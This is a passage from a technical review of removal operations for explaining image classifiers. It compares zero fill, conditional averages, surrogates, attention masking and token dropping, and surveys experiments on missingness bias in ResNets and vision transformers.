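The Shapley value averages a patch's gain when added first and its gain when added second. Under zero fill, patch 1 gains 1 and patch 2 gains 0 in either order, so the scores are 1 and 0. Under the conditional average, whichever patch comes first gains 1 and the other gains 0, so each scores one half, even though the model doesn't use patch 2.

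The redundancy here is in the images, and the model uses only one of the copies. Leave-one-out fails under a different kind of redundancy, where the model responds to either of two patches.

### The causal argument for independent fill

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses almost the same example, with values of 0 and 1, to argue that using the conditional average is a mistake. It treats the model as a physical device whose inputs cause its output. To find out what an input does, we set its value ourselves. This breaks its link with the other inputs, so we should draw their values from their ordinary distribution, without conditioning on the value we set. Whether patch 1 and patch 2 match in the outside world doesn't affect how the device works.

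Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional average but computed it with independent draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was the right quantity, and that bringing the software closer to the stated definition would make it worse.

They also tested both versions on linear models, defining an input's correct attribution as its weight times its distance from its mean. Independent draws came closer to this value. However, the formula is the Shapley value under independent draws, so anyone who doubts this definition has no reason to be persuaded by the test.

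The phrases now used for this dispute come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which argues that the choice between independent fill and the conditional average depends on the purpose. A person refused a loan, for example, wants to know which inputs to the bank's model to change. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by the scores from independent fill. This result is nearly guaranteed, because for this kind of model those scores measure exactly how much the prediction moves when a feature is set to its average. Scores from the conditional average can lead an applicant to change something the model never uses.

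Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and may keep the wrong one. The conditional average recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit across each group. Chen and colleagues still recommend being true to the model for most explanations, since most are meant to explain a particular model.

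Someone debugging an image classifier has needs closer to the loan applicant's than to the biologist's. They may want to know whether the network uses the dog or the owner, and an explanation that credits both because they often appear together doesn't help much.

### What goes wrong with impossible inputs

The argument for independent fill assumes that a model's behaviour on mismatched inputs is evidence of its behaviour on real ones. In the two-patch example, a second model could output 101 times patch 1 minus 100 times patch 2. It would give the same output as the first model on every image that can occur, but its Shapley values with a zero fill would be 101 and −100. The conditional average would still give one half each. Frye and colleagues prove more generally that explanations based on the conditional average are the same for any two models that agree on the data, while those based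 on independent fill can differ by any amount.

A developer can exploit this difference. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when they switched the recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. Its Shapley value for sex was zero under independent draws, while the conditional average gave similar explanations for both networks. The new network presumably gets from other columns much of the information it used to get from the sex column. Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that it has stopped using that column, but the zero would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination.

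Frye and colleagues also built a problem with a known answer. Each example had 20 numbers. In ordinary examples, all 20 lay near 0 or all lay near 1, while in outliers the first five lay near the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier. The explanations should then have given those five numbers the five highest scores, but with independent draws, a quarter failed to do so at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. The known answer describes how they built the data, so this test favours the conditional average, just as the linear test favoured the alternative. The cause of the errors is more informative than their frequency, because splicing together two ordinary examples often produces an outlier, which means the procedure created the anomaly it was supposed to explain.

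The conditional average has its own drawback. For a very accurate classifier, it describes which parts of the image predict the label but gives little information about which of them the network uses. If $f$ equals the true probability of the label given the whole image, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ equals the true probability of the label given the remaining patches. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data with ten yes-or-no features by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets. The importance scores from those models agreed with the conditional scores of the single original model.

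### Accidents of training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual objection about unfamiliar inputs too weak. They point out that, for one trained model, the reason confidence fell is unambiguous, because we changed the input and the model responded. Asking what the model would have done if partial inputs had been familiar is asking about a differently trained model. If they are right, separating the effect of lost evidence from the effect of the operation requires comparing the real model with a hypothetical one.

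Hase and colleagues' own objection concerns what people expect from an explanation. They imagine a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative and never sees the mask token during this training. To measure a word's importance, we replace it with the mask token and compare the outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two training runs with different random seeds both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. The word's importance is then 0.45 in one model and 0.05 in the other, although both have learned the same thing about it. Readers expect importance scores to reflect what a model has learned from data, but here the scores mostly reflect the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

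A model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs also affects how explanations are scored. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most lowered a text classifier's confidence. When they had also trained the classifier on partial inputs, the largest drops found by random search were smaller on every dataset, by up to 24 percentage points. An ordinary classifier hasn't been trained on partial inputs, so it is easier to find a combination of words whose removal pushes its confidence to 0 or 1. This can make the classifier look easier to explain than it is.

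This argument supports any procedure in which the model has learned to handle missing input, not the conditional average specifically. The proposed remedy is to include partial inputs with the correct labels in the original training, so that the model we explain is also the model we use.

### A surrogate learns the conditional average

Many classifiers already exist and nobody wants to replace them. In their work on vision transformers, Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy, the surrogate $g$, to reproduce the original model's predictions from partial images. They draw an image, pick a number of patches between 0 and 196 with equal probability, keep that many at random, and minimise

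$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ and $g(x_S)$ are the full lists of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_y \log(p_y/q_y)$ measures how far list $p$ is from list $q$ and is zero only when they are equal.

The training never mentions the conditional average, but the best possible surrogate computes it. Fix a set of remaining patches. Many images could contain them, and the original model may give each a different prediction, but the surrogate receives the same input every time and has to give one answer. In the divergence, $g$ appears only in the term $-\sum_y f_y \log g_y$. That term is linear in $f$, so averaging it over the possible images just replaces $f$ with its average:

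$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(f(X)\,\|\,g(x_S)) \mid x_S\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]\,\|\,g(x_S)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on $g$, and the divergence on the right is smallest when $g$ equals the conditional average, $g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$. For example, if two equally likely images share the remaining patches and the original model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, the best output for $g$ is 0.7. Frye and colleagues had earlier trained surrogates with a squared error, which has the same optimum because the mean minimises the average squared distance.

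The proof does not depend on how missing patches are indicated to the surrogate, so attention masking and a zero fill lead to the same optimum, except in the rare case where a real patch looks exactly like the fill. Any difference between them after fine-tuning must therefore come from imperfect training.

When an experiment compares predictions on partial images with predictions on full ones, a lower average divergence means that the partial-image predictions are closer to the conditional average, because the constant in the equation is the same for every removal operation. Such an experiment can rank masking against grey squares, but only if one accepts the conditional average as the definition of absence.

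The theorem describes a surrogate with unlimited data and capacity, which a real one only approximates. The surrogate is also a different network from the one we want to explain. In the two-patch example, the original model ignores patch 2, while a good surrogate has to learn to use it whenever patch 1 is missing. Hase and colleagues make a similar objection to a separate model that other researchers trained only to evaluate explanations, because its scores may not be faithful to the model that does the task. This objection applies less to a surrogate, because it imitates the original model's predictions, including the mistakes. But a surrogate can match those predictions while relying on different patches.

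### Why a linear model can have two best explanations

Explanations can depend on the fill even when unfamiliar inputs are not the cause, as *Back to the Baseline* illustrates with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For example, if two patches have weights 1 and 3 and values 4 and 1, the output is 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. Setting patch 1 to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting patch 2 to zero lowers it by 3. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, the output rises on average by 0.5 for patch 1 and by 1.5 for patch 2. Patch 1 therefore has the larger effect under zero fill, but patch 2 does under added noise.

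The paper turns this into two propositions about the deletion test. Under zero fill, the best attributions rank patches by weight times value. In a linear model, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) all do this. The paper concludes that under added noise, the best attributions rank patches by weight alone, as plain gradient maps do.

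The proof of the noise proposition has a sign error. Deletion scores are better when the output falls early, but adding positive noise to a patch with a positive weight raises the output. If we disturb patch 1 first, the output goes to 7.5 and then 9, a total of 16.5. If we disturb patch 2 first, it goes to 8.5 and then 9, a total of 17.5. The lower total is better, so patch 1 should come first, as under zero fill, and ranking by weight gives the worst order. The zero-fill proof also drops a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct. The noise proposition would hold if the noise lowered the inputs, or if the test measured only the size of each change. It also doesn't describe the fills in the paper's experiments, where noise overwrites the pixels.

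Even among fixed fills, the choice of fill can change which patch deletion favours removing first. Replacing a value $x_i$ with a fill $b$ lowers the output of a linear model by $w_i(x_i - b)$. With $b = 0$, the drops for patches 1 and 2 are 4 and 3, so deletion favours removing patch 1 first. With $b = -1$, the drops are 5 and 6, so it favours removing patch 2 first.

A linear model applies the same rule to every input, so it does not behave erratically far from its training data. The two fills give different results because the reference for the patch is different in each case. Even a network that handled every fill sensibly could therefore produce different rankings under different fills. The instability that *Back to the Baseline* measured in real networks thus need not come entirely from unfamiliar images.

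### Removing information without leaving familiar ground

*Back to the Baseline* proposes that a good fill should remove the information in the region and keep the image close to those the model was trained on. The paper measures removal by how far the model's raw class scores fall as the fill spreads over the image, and closeness by comparing the model's internal features for the altered image with those of the nearest training image. None of the existing fills it tested did well on both measures. Those that removed more information generally produced images further from the training images.

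Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. In the two-patch example, if patch 1 is 1 and we remove patch 2, the only fill that gives a possible image is 1, the value we removed. Any other fill removes the information but creates an image that cannot exist. Patches in natural images constrain each other less strictly, but the same trade-off arises whenever the surroundings reveal what a patch contains.

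Generated fills are the most realistic, but the paper objects to them, using the example of huskies and wolves from Ribeiro and colleagues. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on the snow in the background. A faithful attribution map marks the snow, so the deletion test removes it first. The generator then uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap, which puts the snow back. The prediction does not change, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. If a map marks the animal instead, the generator may replace it with more snow and add to the evidence. In another of the paper's examples, one map selected scattered pixels and another a structured region, but the generator restored much the same content for both, and the two maps got identical deletion scores. The paper concludes that a fill should not depend on the image.

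Defenders of realistic fills can answer that an unrealistic fill tests the model on inputs it was never meant to handle. Frye and colleagues describe evaluating a model outside its "domain of validity" as a garbage-in-garbage-out problem.

The reply is right about the risk, but the generator is still unsuitable for grading. When a patch of snow is surrounded by snow, a generator that repaints the snow gives the correct conditional average, because the patch adds no information beyond what its neighbours provide. The test, however, is meant to determine whether the classifier relies on snow, and it cannot do that if the generator keeps putting the snow back. A single generated picture is also a poor estimate of the conditional average when large regions are missing. If 70% of the plausible backgrounds have snow, the most likely completion always shows snow, while the average also includes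 the 30% without it.

The paper computes its own fill, an image that brings the features entering the model's last layer as near zero as possible while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the dataset. This fill is specific to one model and the same for every photograph, and it gave a better trade-off than the alternatives. But the zero-feature requirement applies only to an image made entirely of fill. There is no guarantee that the model will behave sensibly on an image that is part photograph and part fill, which is what most steps of the deletion test use.

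### The hidden fill in attention masking

Attention masking seems to escape the dilemma because it has no fill. Correct masking keeps all the removed content out of the prediction, so it meets the first requirement exactly. It also cannot put the snow back, because no snow enters the network once every snowy patch is removed.

Inside each attention head, masking is equivalent to filling in the removed patches. Suppose a token gives a share $a$ of its attention to those patches. Masking divides its other weights by $1 - a$, so the token receives a weighted average $m$ of the remaining value vectors. Keeping the original weights and replacing each removed value vector with $m$ gives the same result, since $(1-a)m + am = m$. So each head behaves as if the removed patches contained the average of what that token still attends to. Like a generated fill, this one depends on the image, but no model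 has been trained to make it plausible.

In a small invented model, attention masking gives Shapley values halfway between those from zero fill and those from the conditional average. The model uses one attention head to produce the output of the two-patch example. The class token's attention score is 10 for patch 1 and 0 for both patch 2 and itself, and its own value is 0. Patch 1 therefore gets more than 99.9% of the attention, and patch 2 has almost no effect on the output. When we mask patch 1, patch 2 and the class token each get half the attention, so the output is 0.5. The Shapley values are then about 0.75 for patch 1 and 0.25 for patch 2, compared with 1 and 0 under zero fill and 0.5 each under the conditional average.

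The result depends on details that hardly affect the model's output on full images. If the class token's score for itself is −10, masking patch 1 gives all the attention to patch 2, and the Shapley values are one half each. If that score is 5, almost all the attention goes to the class token, and the Shapley values are close to 1 and 0. The outputs of these versions differ by less than 1% on full images, so ordinary training does little to favor one over another. Hase and colleagues warn about this situation, in which the explanation depends on something the model had no data to learn from.

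The second requirement, staying close to the training distribution, therefore also applies to masking, but to the network's internal states rather than the picture. One could check this with the same nearest-neighbour measure, since it compares features inside the model.

Hase and colleagues offer some evidence from text. They removed random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and measured accuracy. In models without special training, attention masking and the mask token preserved accuracy best. Deleting words from the sequence did up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking, probably because deletion shifts the later words to new positions. Token dropping in vision transformers avoids this problem. In models trained on partial inputs, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher and the differences between removal operations almost vanished.

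Fine-tuning can also resolve the ambiguity in the two-patch model. The surrogate's training includes cases where patch 1 is masked and the full-image output is 1, so it penalises an output of 0.5 and favours attention scores that make the network rely on patch 2. Masking then agrees with the conditional average, but fine-tuning has changed how the model uses patch 2. Under the causal argument for independent fill, the model's original use of patch 2 is what should be explained.

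## Controlled experiments on predictions from partial images

Ordinary training on full images does little to determine how a network handles missing patches, so researchers need to test this by removing patches and checking the predictions before computing any attribution. Two detailed studies from 2022 ran this test, and their conclusions differ on whether a vision transformer needs extra training to handle partial images.

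### Drift towards mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues trained two networks of similar size on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S). They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 validation images, painting them black for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. They removed the patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, and used a saliency map from a ResNet-50 to rank the patches for both networks.

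Their first measure looks at all the images together. If $p_c$ is the share of images for which label $c$ is the network's top prediction, the class entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

ImageNet has 1,000 labels with equal numbers of validation images, so a good classifier's predicted labels have an entropy close to log 1000 = 6.9. If the classifier assigned half of the images to one label and spread the rest evenly, the entropy would fall to about 4.1.

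The ResNet's entropy fell severely as the black patches accumulated. With half of each image gone, its predictions had drifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's were still spread almost evenly. Lost evidence alone would not produce the ResNet's pattern. A network that can't see a dog's head may confuse two breeds, but that is no reason to answer "crossword puzzle" for dogs and boats alike. (Entropy has to fall at the very end for any network, because all images look the same once every patch is gone.)

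The second measure is how often the top label changes. The ResNet's label changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, although another ResNet was used to rank the patches. The transformer kept its original label for many images even with large parts missing.

The third measure covers only the images whose label changed and scores how close the new label is to the old one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. For a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". With a quarter of the image removed, the ResNet's new labels were already largely unrelated to the picture.

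Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with other convolutional networks and other fills, including the mean colour and random noise, and got similar results. The bias was weaker with very large patches and with blur, which leaves some of the content in place. The effect of patch size suggests that the pattern of the squares matters as well as their colour.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found more direct evidence for this. Blacking out random patches lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient patches first. If lost evidence were the main cause of the drop, blacking out the salient patches first should have lowered accuracy faster. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches tend to be adjacent, and a single black block looks less like a maze than scattered squares do.

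In another test, which resembles the example of the dog and its owner, Jain and colleagues trained both kinds of network to list the objects in everyday photographs. They then removed the people from 21,634 images and checked whether the other listed objects stayed the same. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Some changes may be reasonable, since a person can be real evidence for a nearby object such as a surfboard. But the same people were missing for both networks, so the ResNet's additional changes probably come at least partly from the black shapes.

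### Architecture, training and the removal operation

The main comparison in this study changes both the network and the removal operation, so it doesn't show how much dropping tokens helps. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues ran the same ViT-S with black patches and with dropped tokens. Dropping tokens led to less bias than black patches on all three measures, but the transformer with black patches was already much less biased than the ResNet.

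In an earlier experiment, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, 2021) blacked out random patches in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With half of the patches black, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, 70%. DeiT-S scores 79.8% on intact images, so a removal method that lost no accuracy could add only about 10 points, while the gap between the two networks under the same black patches is 70 points. Most of the advantage in Jain and colleagues' main comparison therefore probably comes from the network rather than the removal method.

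This like-for-like test used only one transformer and one fill, black, which Balasubramanian and Feizi found did more harm to a ResNet-50 than grey. Jain and colleagues tried other fills only on convolutional networks when they measured the bias in predictions. Their result supports dropping tokens over painting them black, but the advantage over filling with the mean colour could be smaller.

Naseer and colleagues also tested whole images, shrinking each to 128 by 128 pixels and placing it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 canvas. The object loses some detail but stays in view. Averaged over the four corners, DeiT-S reached 62.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The black surroundings and smaller size were enough to make ResNet-50 misclassify most images.

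They attribute the transformer's tolerance to attention. In early layers, attention covered the whole image, including the black patches, but in later layers it concentrated on the visible patches. Occluding half the image also changed the class token less than it changed the ResNet's features. The correlation between the original and occluded versions was 0.77 for the class token in DeiT-B, the Base-size model, and 0.13 for the ResNet's final features. A trained transformer can thus partly ignore a black patch without attention masking, which helps explain why masking adds only a modest improvement.

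DeiT is trained with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which is a possible confounder. Jain and colleagues ruled this out for their own comparison by training both networks with only random crops and horizontal flips. The transformer still did far better, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation.

Not all convolutional networks are necessarily fragile. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) set random patches to zero in 5,000 ImageNet images. The models they tested included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design choices and training methods from transformers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The scores on intact images are unusually high, so these images were probably easier than average.

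| Network | Intact | Half removed, 16-pixel squares | Half removed, 8-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 97 | 70 | 24 |
| ViT-S (small) | 96 | 85 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-B (larger) | 98 | 89 | 58 |
| ViT-B (larger) | 98 | 89 | 40 |
| Swin-B (larger) | 98 | 93 | 88 |

With 16-pixel squares, the larger ConvNeXt matches the transformer of the same class. ResNet-50 is the outlier, and much of the literature on missingness bias uses it to represent convolutional networks.

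With 8-pixel squares, ViT-B falls from 89% to 40%, although the same share of the image is missing. The likely reason is the patch grid. When the squares match the grid, half of the tokens are intact. When the squares are half as wide, each patch contains four of them, so only about one patch in 16 is intact and seven in eight are part picture and part black. Attention can't exclude the black part of a patch without excluding the rest. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so the small squares still line up with its grid, and it loses little.

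Naseer and colleagues had tested the effect of patch alignment by shifting their squares off the grid. The transformers still beat ResNet-50, but the accuracy of the largest one, ViT-L, dropped significantly. Tests that paint over whole patches therefore show pixel occlusion under the conditions that suit it best in a transformer. Superpixels and object outlines cut through patches, so the case for token operations could be stronger there, although these operations can only remove whole patches.

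### Natural occlusion as a comparison

Photographs often show objects partly hidden behind others, so a network's training data includes some partial views. If its predictions remain accurate when natural obstructions hide part of an object but fail when black squares hide a similar amount, the squares themselves are the main cause of the failure.

For *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) collected images of 23 kinds of object, mostly animals, at three levels of natural occlusion. They fine-tuned each network on unobstructed images only and asked 20 people to classify some of the test images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 17 points, from 76% when nothing hid the object to 59% when more than half of it was hidden. People's accuracy fell 15 points, from 95% to 80%, so most of ResNet-50's loss may be due to missing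 information that people couldn't recover either.

This is very different from a fall to 0.1%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because choosing among 23 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000, and hiding half of an object is not the same as hiding half of an image. Even so, the contrast is strong evidence that the collapse in accuracy is mostly a side effect of using black patches.

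In the same data, Kassaw and colleagues found that transformers were the most accurate at every level of occlusion, including none, but that as occlusion increased, all the networks lost accuracy at about the same rate. Swin-B, the most accurate, fell from 92% to 74%, as large a loss as the ResNet's. The transformers' lead on natural occlusion therefore came mostly from their higher general accuracy. Their special robustness is to artificial squares, the kind of occlusion that matters for explanations.

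### Several operations on the same transformer

Covert and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the removal operation. They trained ViT-Base classifiers on three datasets: ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, normal or abnormal) and a collection of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. They removed random sets of patches in five ways without further training:

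- attention masking before the softmax
- setting the attention weights to zero after the softmax
- setting the patches' pixels to zero
- setting the token embeddings to zero
- replacing the patches with random ones from the dataset

They also fine-tuned two copies of each classifier to reproduce its full-image predictions from partial images, one with attention masking and one with zeroed patches.

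The score was the KL divergence between the predictions on the full and partial images. Lower is better, but even a perfect removal operation would not score zero when the removed regions contained real evidence for the prediction.

Most of the options worked well with less than 25% of the patches missing, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. With more patches missing, the predictions of all the untuned options, including attention masking, moved away from the full-image predictions. Covert and colleagues do not name a best untuned option in their discussion. The two fine-tuned networks did best at every level of removal and performed about equally well.

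The fine-tuned networks tied, as the theory predicts, since both have the same optimum. The choice between masking and zeroed pixels therefore hardly matters for these predictions once a network has been fine-tuned on the method it will be used with. Hase and colleagues' text classifiers behaved the same way.

Leave-one-out stays far below the 25% threshold. Deletion curves, Shapley values and the version of RISE that Covert and colleagues used, which typically removes about half of the patches, rely mostly on values of $v(S)$ from the range where an untuned network is unreliable.

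Another of their measurements shows how well a fine-tuned network can classify partial images. As a reference for deletion scores, they removed patches in random order from 1,000 images and computed the area under the curve of the correct label's probability. This area is the average probability over the whole run, including the nearly empty images at the end. It was 0.951 on ImageNette and 0.847 on X-rays that the network had classified as abnormal. An abnormality can be small, so removing patches at random is more likely to take away the evidence for it.

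### Why the two studies disagree about retraining

Jain and colleagues also trained new copies of their networks with half the patches missing from every training image. The new ResNet changed its label much less often on partial images than the original, while the new transformer behaved almost exactly like the old one. They concluded that retraining is important for convolutional networks but unnecessary for transformers with dropped tokens. Covert and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning was necessary once many patches were missing.

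One difference is that Jain and colleagues tracked the top label, whereas Covert and colleagues compared all the probabilities. Suppose a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 on the full image and 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 on a partial one. The top label is the same, so this doesn't count as a flip, but the KL divergence is 0.41 and an attribution method would record a drop of 0.40 in the first label's probability. If most of that drop is a side effect of the removal, the attribution is wrong even though the label didn't change.

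But this can't be the whole explanation, because Covert and colleagues also measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the most probable label is correct, and found a similar pattern. The studies also used different datasets and networks. One used a ViT-S trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the other used ViT-Base classifiers for much smaller datasets with 2 to 37 labels. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

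The two kinds of retraining also differ in how much of each image was missing during training. Jain and colleagues always trained their new networks on half-full images, so these networks are a good reference for half-full images but a weaker one for images with 10% of their patches left. Covert and colleagues drew the number of missing patches uniformly from the whole range. The matching flip curves show that retraining hardly changed how stable the labels were, but Shapley values depend on the probabilities, which can differ even if the original and retrained transformers flip equally often.

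Later work on the top label mostly agrees with Jain and colleagues. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, in a 2026 experiment on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, ranked patches by a score that turned out to be highest mainly in the background. Masking the highest-scoring patches in the input image left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, by up to 1.2%, even with more than half of the patches gone. Masking the lowest-scoring ones, which included more of the object, cut it by up to 60%. So even crude pixel occlusion of most of an image need not disturb a transformer's top label if the object survives. (Some of the masked background may have been misleading, which would hide a small bias.)

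*TinyDrop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops tokens from vision transformers without retraining them. A small network estimates which tokens matter, and the larger transformer processes only those. This reduced computation by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. The result is encouraging for token dropping, but the method drops only tokens estimated to be unimportant, whereas an explanation method also has to remove important ones. Accuracy also doesn't measure the probabilities of the other labels.

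*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and states that tokens can be discarded entirely without causing missingness bias. It illustrates this with partial images that a transformer still classifies correctly and a ResNet-50 does not. These examples show that the top label can stay the same when tokens are discarded, but they don't rule out the shifts in probability that Covert and colleagues measured.

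The 2022 results give little reason to retrain a vision transformer for an explanation that removes a few patches or depends only on whether the label changes. When an explanation uses probabilities from mostly empty images, Covert and colleagues' results are more relevant, and they favour fine-tuning.

### Networks that have trained with missing patches

A classifier trained on partial images from the start needs no fine-tuned copy, because missing patches are part of its normal input. Covert and colleagues show that if a network is trained to predict the correct labels from randomly masked images, its best possible output for a set of visible patches $x_S$ is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of each label given those patches.

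They trained an ImageNette classifier this way. When they removed image patches in random order, its probability for the correct label averaged 0.957, compared with 0.951 for the fine-tuned copy of the ordinary classifier, a difference within the margin of error.

Whether masking disrupts such a network less than a grey square depends on which of them it was trained with, so it is more useful to ask whether the removals in the explanation resemble those in training. Random masks are scattered, but following a good attribution map often removes one compact object. There are about $10^{47}$ ways to choose 50 patches out of 196, so training will almost never include the set that forms the outline of a dog. The network therefore has to generalise from scattered gaps to compact ones, and experiments with random removal don't test whether it can.

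Training can also build tolerance to missing patches less directly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* treats retraining on masked inputs as a kind of data augmentation, and augmentation with other aims can have a similar effect. *MixPro* (2023) combines patches from different training images, and a DeiT-S trained with it was more accurate than an ordinary DeiT-S at every level of occlusion. *DropKey* (2022) randomly hides keys from the attention layers during training, which is close to attention masking. With 30% of the patches removed from small images of 100 classes, a network trained this way reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for one trained with conventional dropout.

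*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found the same among networks trained on images and their captions. Two networks with the same architecture and input size differed in robustness, mainly because one had stronger augmentation and better training data. Knowing that a network is a vision transformer is therefore not enough to predict how missing patches will affect it.

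Many current networks first train on unlabeled images, often with some patches hidden. *CODI* (2026) presents a training method of this kind and tests it by occluding random patches. Its advantage over the comparison networks grew as more of the image was hidden, so networks that perform similarly on nearly complete images can differ considerably when most of the image is hidden.

Hiding patches during training doesn't guarantee that a network will tolerate occlusion. *PoseBench* (2026) tested how well the features of ten families of pretrained networks capture an object's pose, including when other things hide most of the object. DINOv2 lost the least when less than a quarter of the surface was visible. BEiT was among those that lost the most, although both families learn partly by predicting hidden patches. DeiT III lost almost nothing, but only because its scores were low at every level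 of visibility. A small drop can therefore mean that there was little performance to lose, which also matters when comparing flip rates.

These newer studies compare networks under one kind of occlusion, so they can't rank removal operations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) tests several operations on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Using 100 examples, it compares attention masking against a padding token, an average token, black or grey fills, and blur. Its masking leaves the embeddings of the removed visual tokens unchanged and blocks attention to them. In such models, a separate image encoder usually processes the whole picture before the language model receives any tokens. If masking starts only after the encoder, the remaining tokens may already contain information from the removed patches, and a stable answer could mean that the content was never fully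 removed.

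## Controlled experiments on the resulting attributions

A prediction from a partial image can be wrong and still lead to a useful attribution map. Suppose that removing patches A, B and C one at a time, without side effects, would lower the network's logit for "dog" (its raw score before the softmax converts scores to probabilities) by 3, 1 and 0. Leave-one-out uses the measured drop as the patch's attribution score. If blacking out each patch lowers the logit by an extra 2, the attribution scores become 5, 3 and 2. Their order is still correct, but C now looks important although the network doesn't use it.

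Penalties that differ between patches do more harm. For instance, a black square may stand out more against a pale wall than against dark fur. If the penalties are 0 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C, the scores become 3, 2 and 4, and the irrelevant patch, C, ranks first.

Side effects carry over in the same way when a method removes many patches at once. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, treat LIME and Shapley values as linear summaries $\phi = A\vartheta$, where $\vartheta$ lists the model's outputs for the partial images and $A$ is a fixed matrix of weights. Write $\vartheta^*$ for the outputs under true absence and $\varepsilon$ for the side effects. Then

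$$\phi = A(\vartheta^* + \varepsilon) = A\vartheta^* + A\varepsilon$$

The side effects therefore add their own attribution map to the correct one. With Shapley values, a side effect that depends only on the number of missing patches adds the same amount to every patch's score, because all patches contribute to it equally. For example, if it lowers the logit of an all-black image by 10, each of the 196 scores rises by 10/196 ≈ 0.05 and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the side effect depends on which patches are missing.

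Decker and colleagues also try to limit how large the error in the scores can be. They compare the actual scores with those of a calibrated model, one whose predictions at 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. With probability $1-\delta$, their theorem bounds the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores by

$$2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

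where $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all choices of removed patches. For 95% confidence the second term is 4.9. But Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4. At that level of confidence the theorem guarantees nothing, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so the size of the error is a question for experiments.

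### When a few black patches change the label

Adding penalties to the true scores makes sense only while the network still responds to the visible part of the image. Naseer and colleagues' test showed that a ResNet-50 has largely stopped doing so once half of the patches are black. LIME typically removes each patch with probability one half, so about 98 of the 196 patches are missing, and almost never fewer than 75. The ResNet has therefore probably already failed on nearly every altered image that LIME learns from.

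To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dog's snout adds 3 to the logit in the intact photograph but only 0.1 in an image that looks like a maze, where the arrangement of the squares moves the logit by about 1 in either direction. If LIME fits 1,000 such images, each of its 196 coefficients has a random error of about 0.07. The largest error among the other 195 patches will be around 0.19, so the map ranks the snout below patches that have no effect. More images would reduce the random error, but the snout's coefficient would still be near 0.1 instead of 3.

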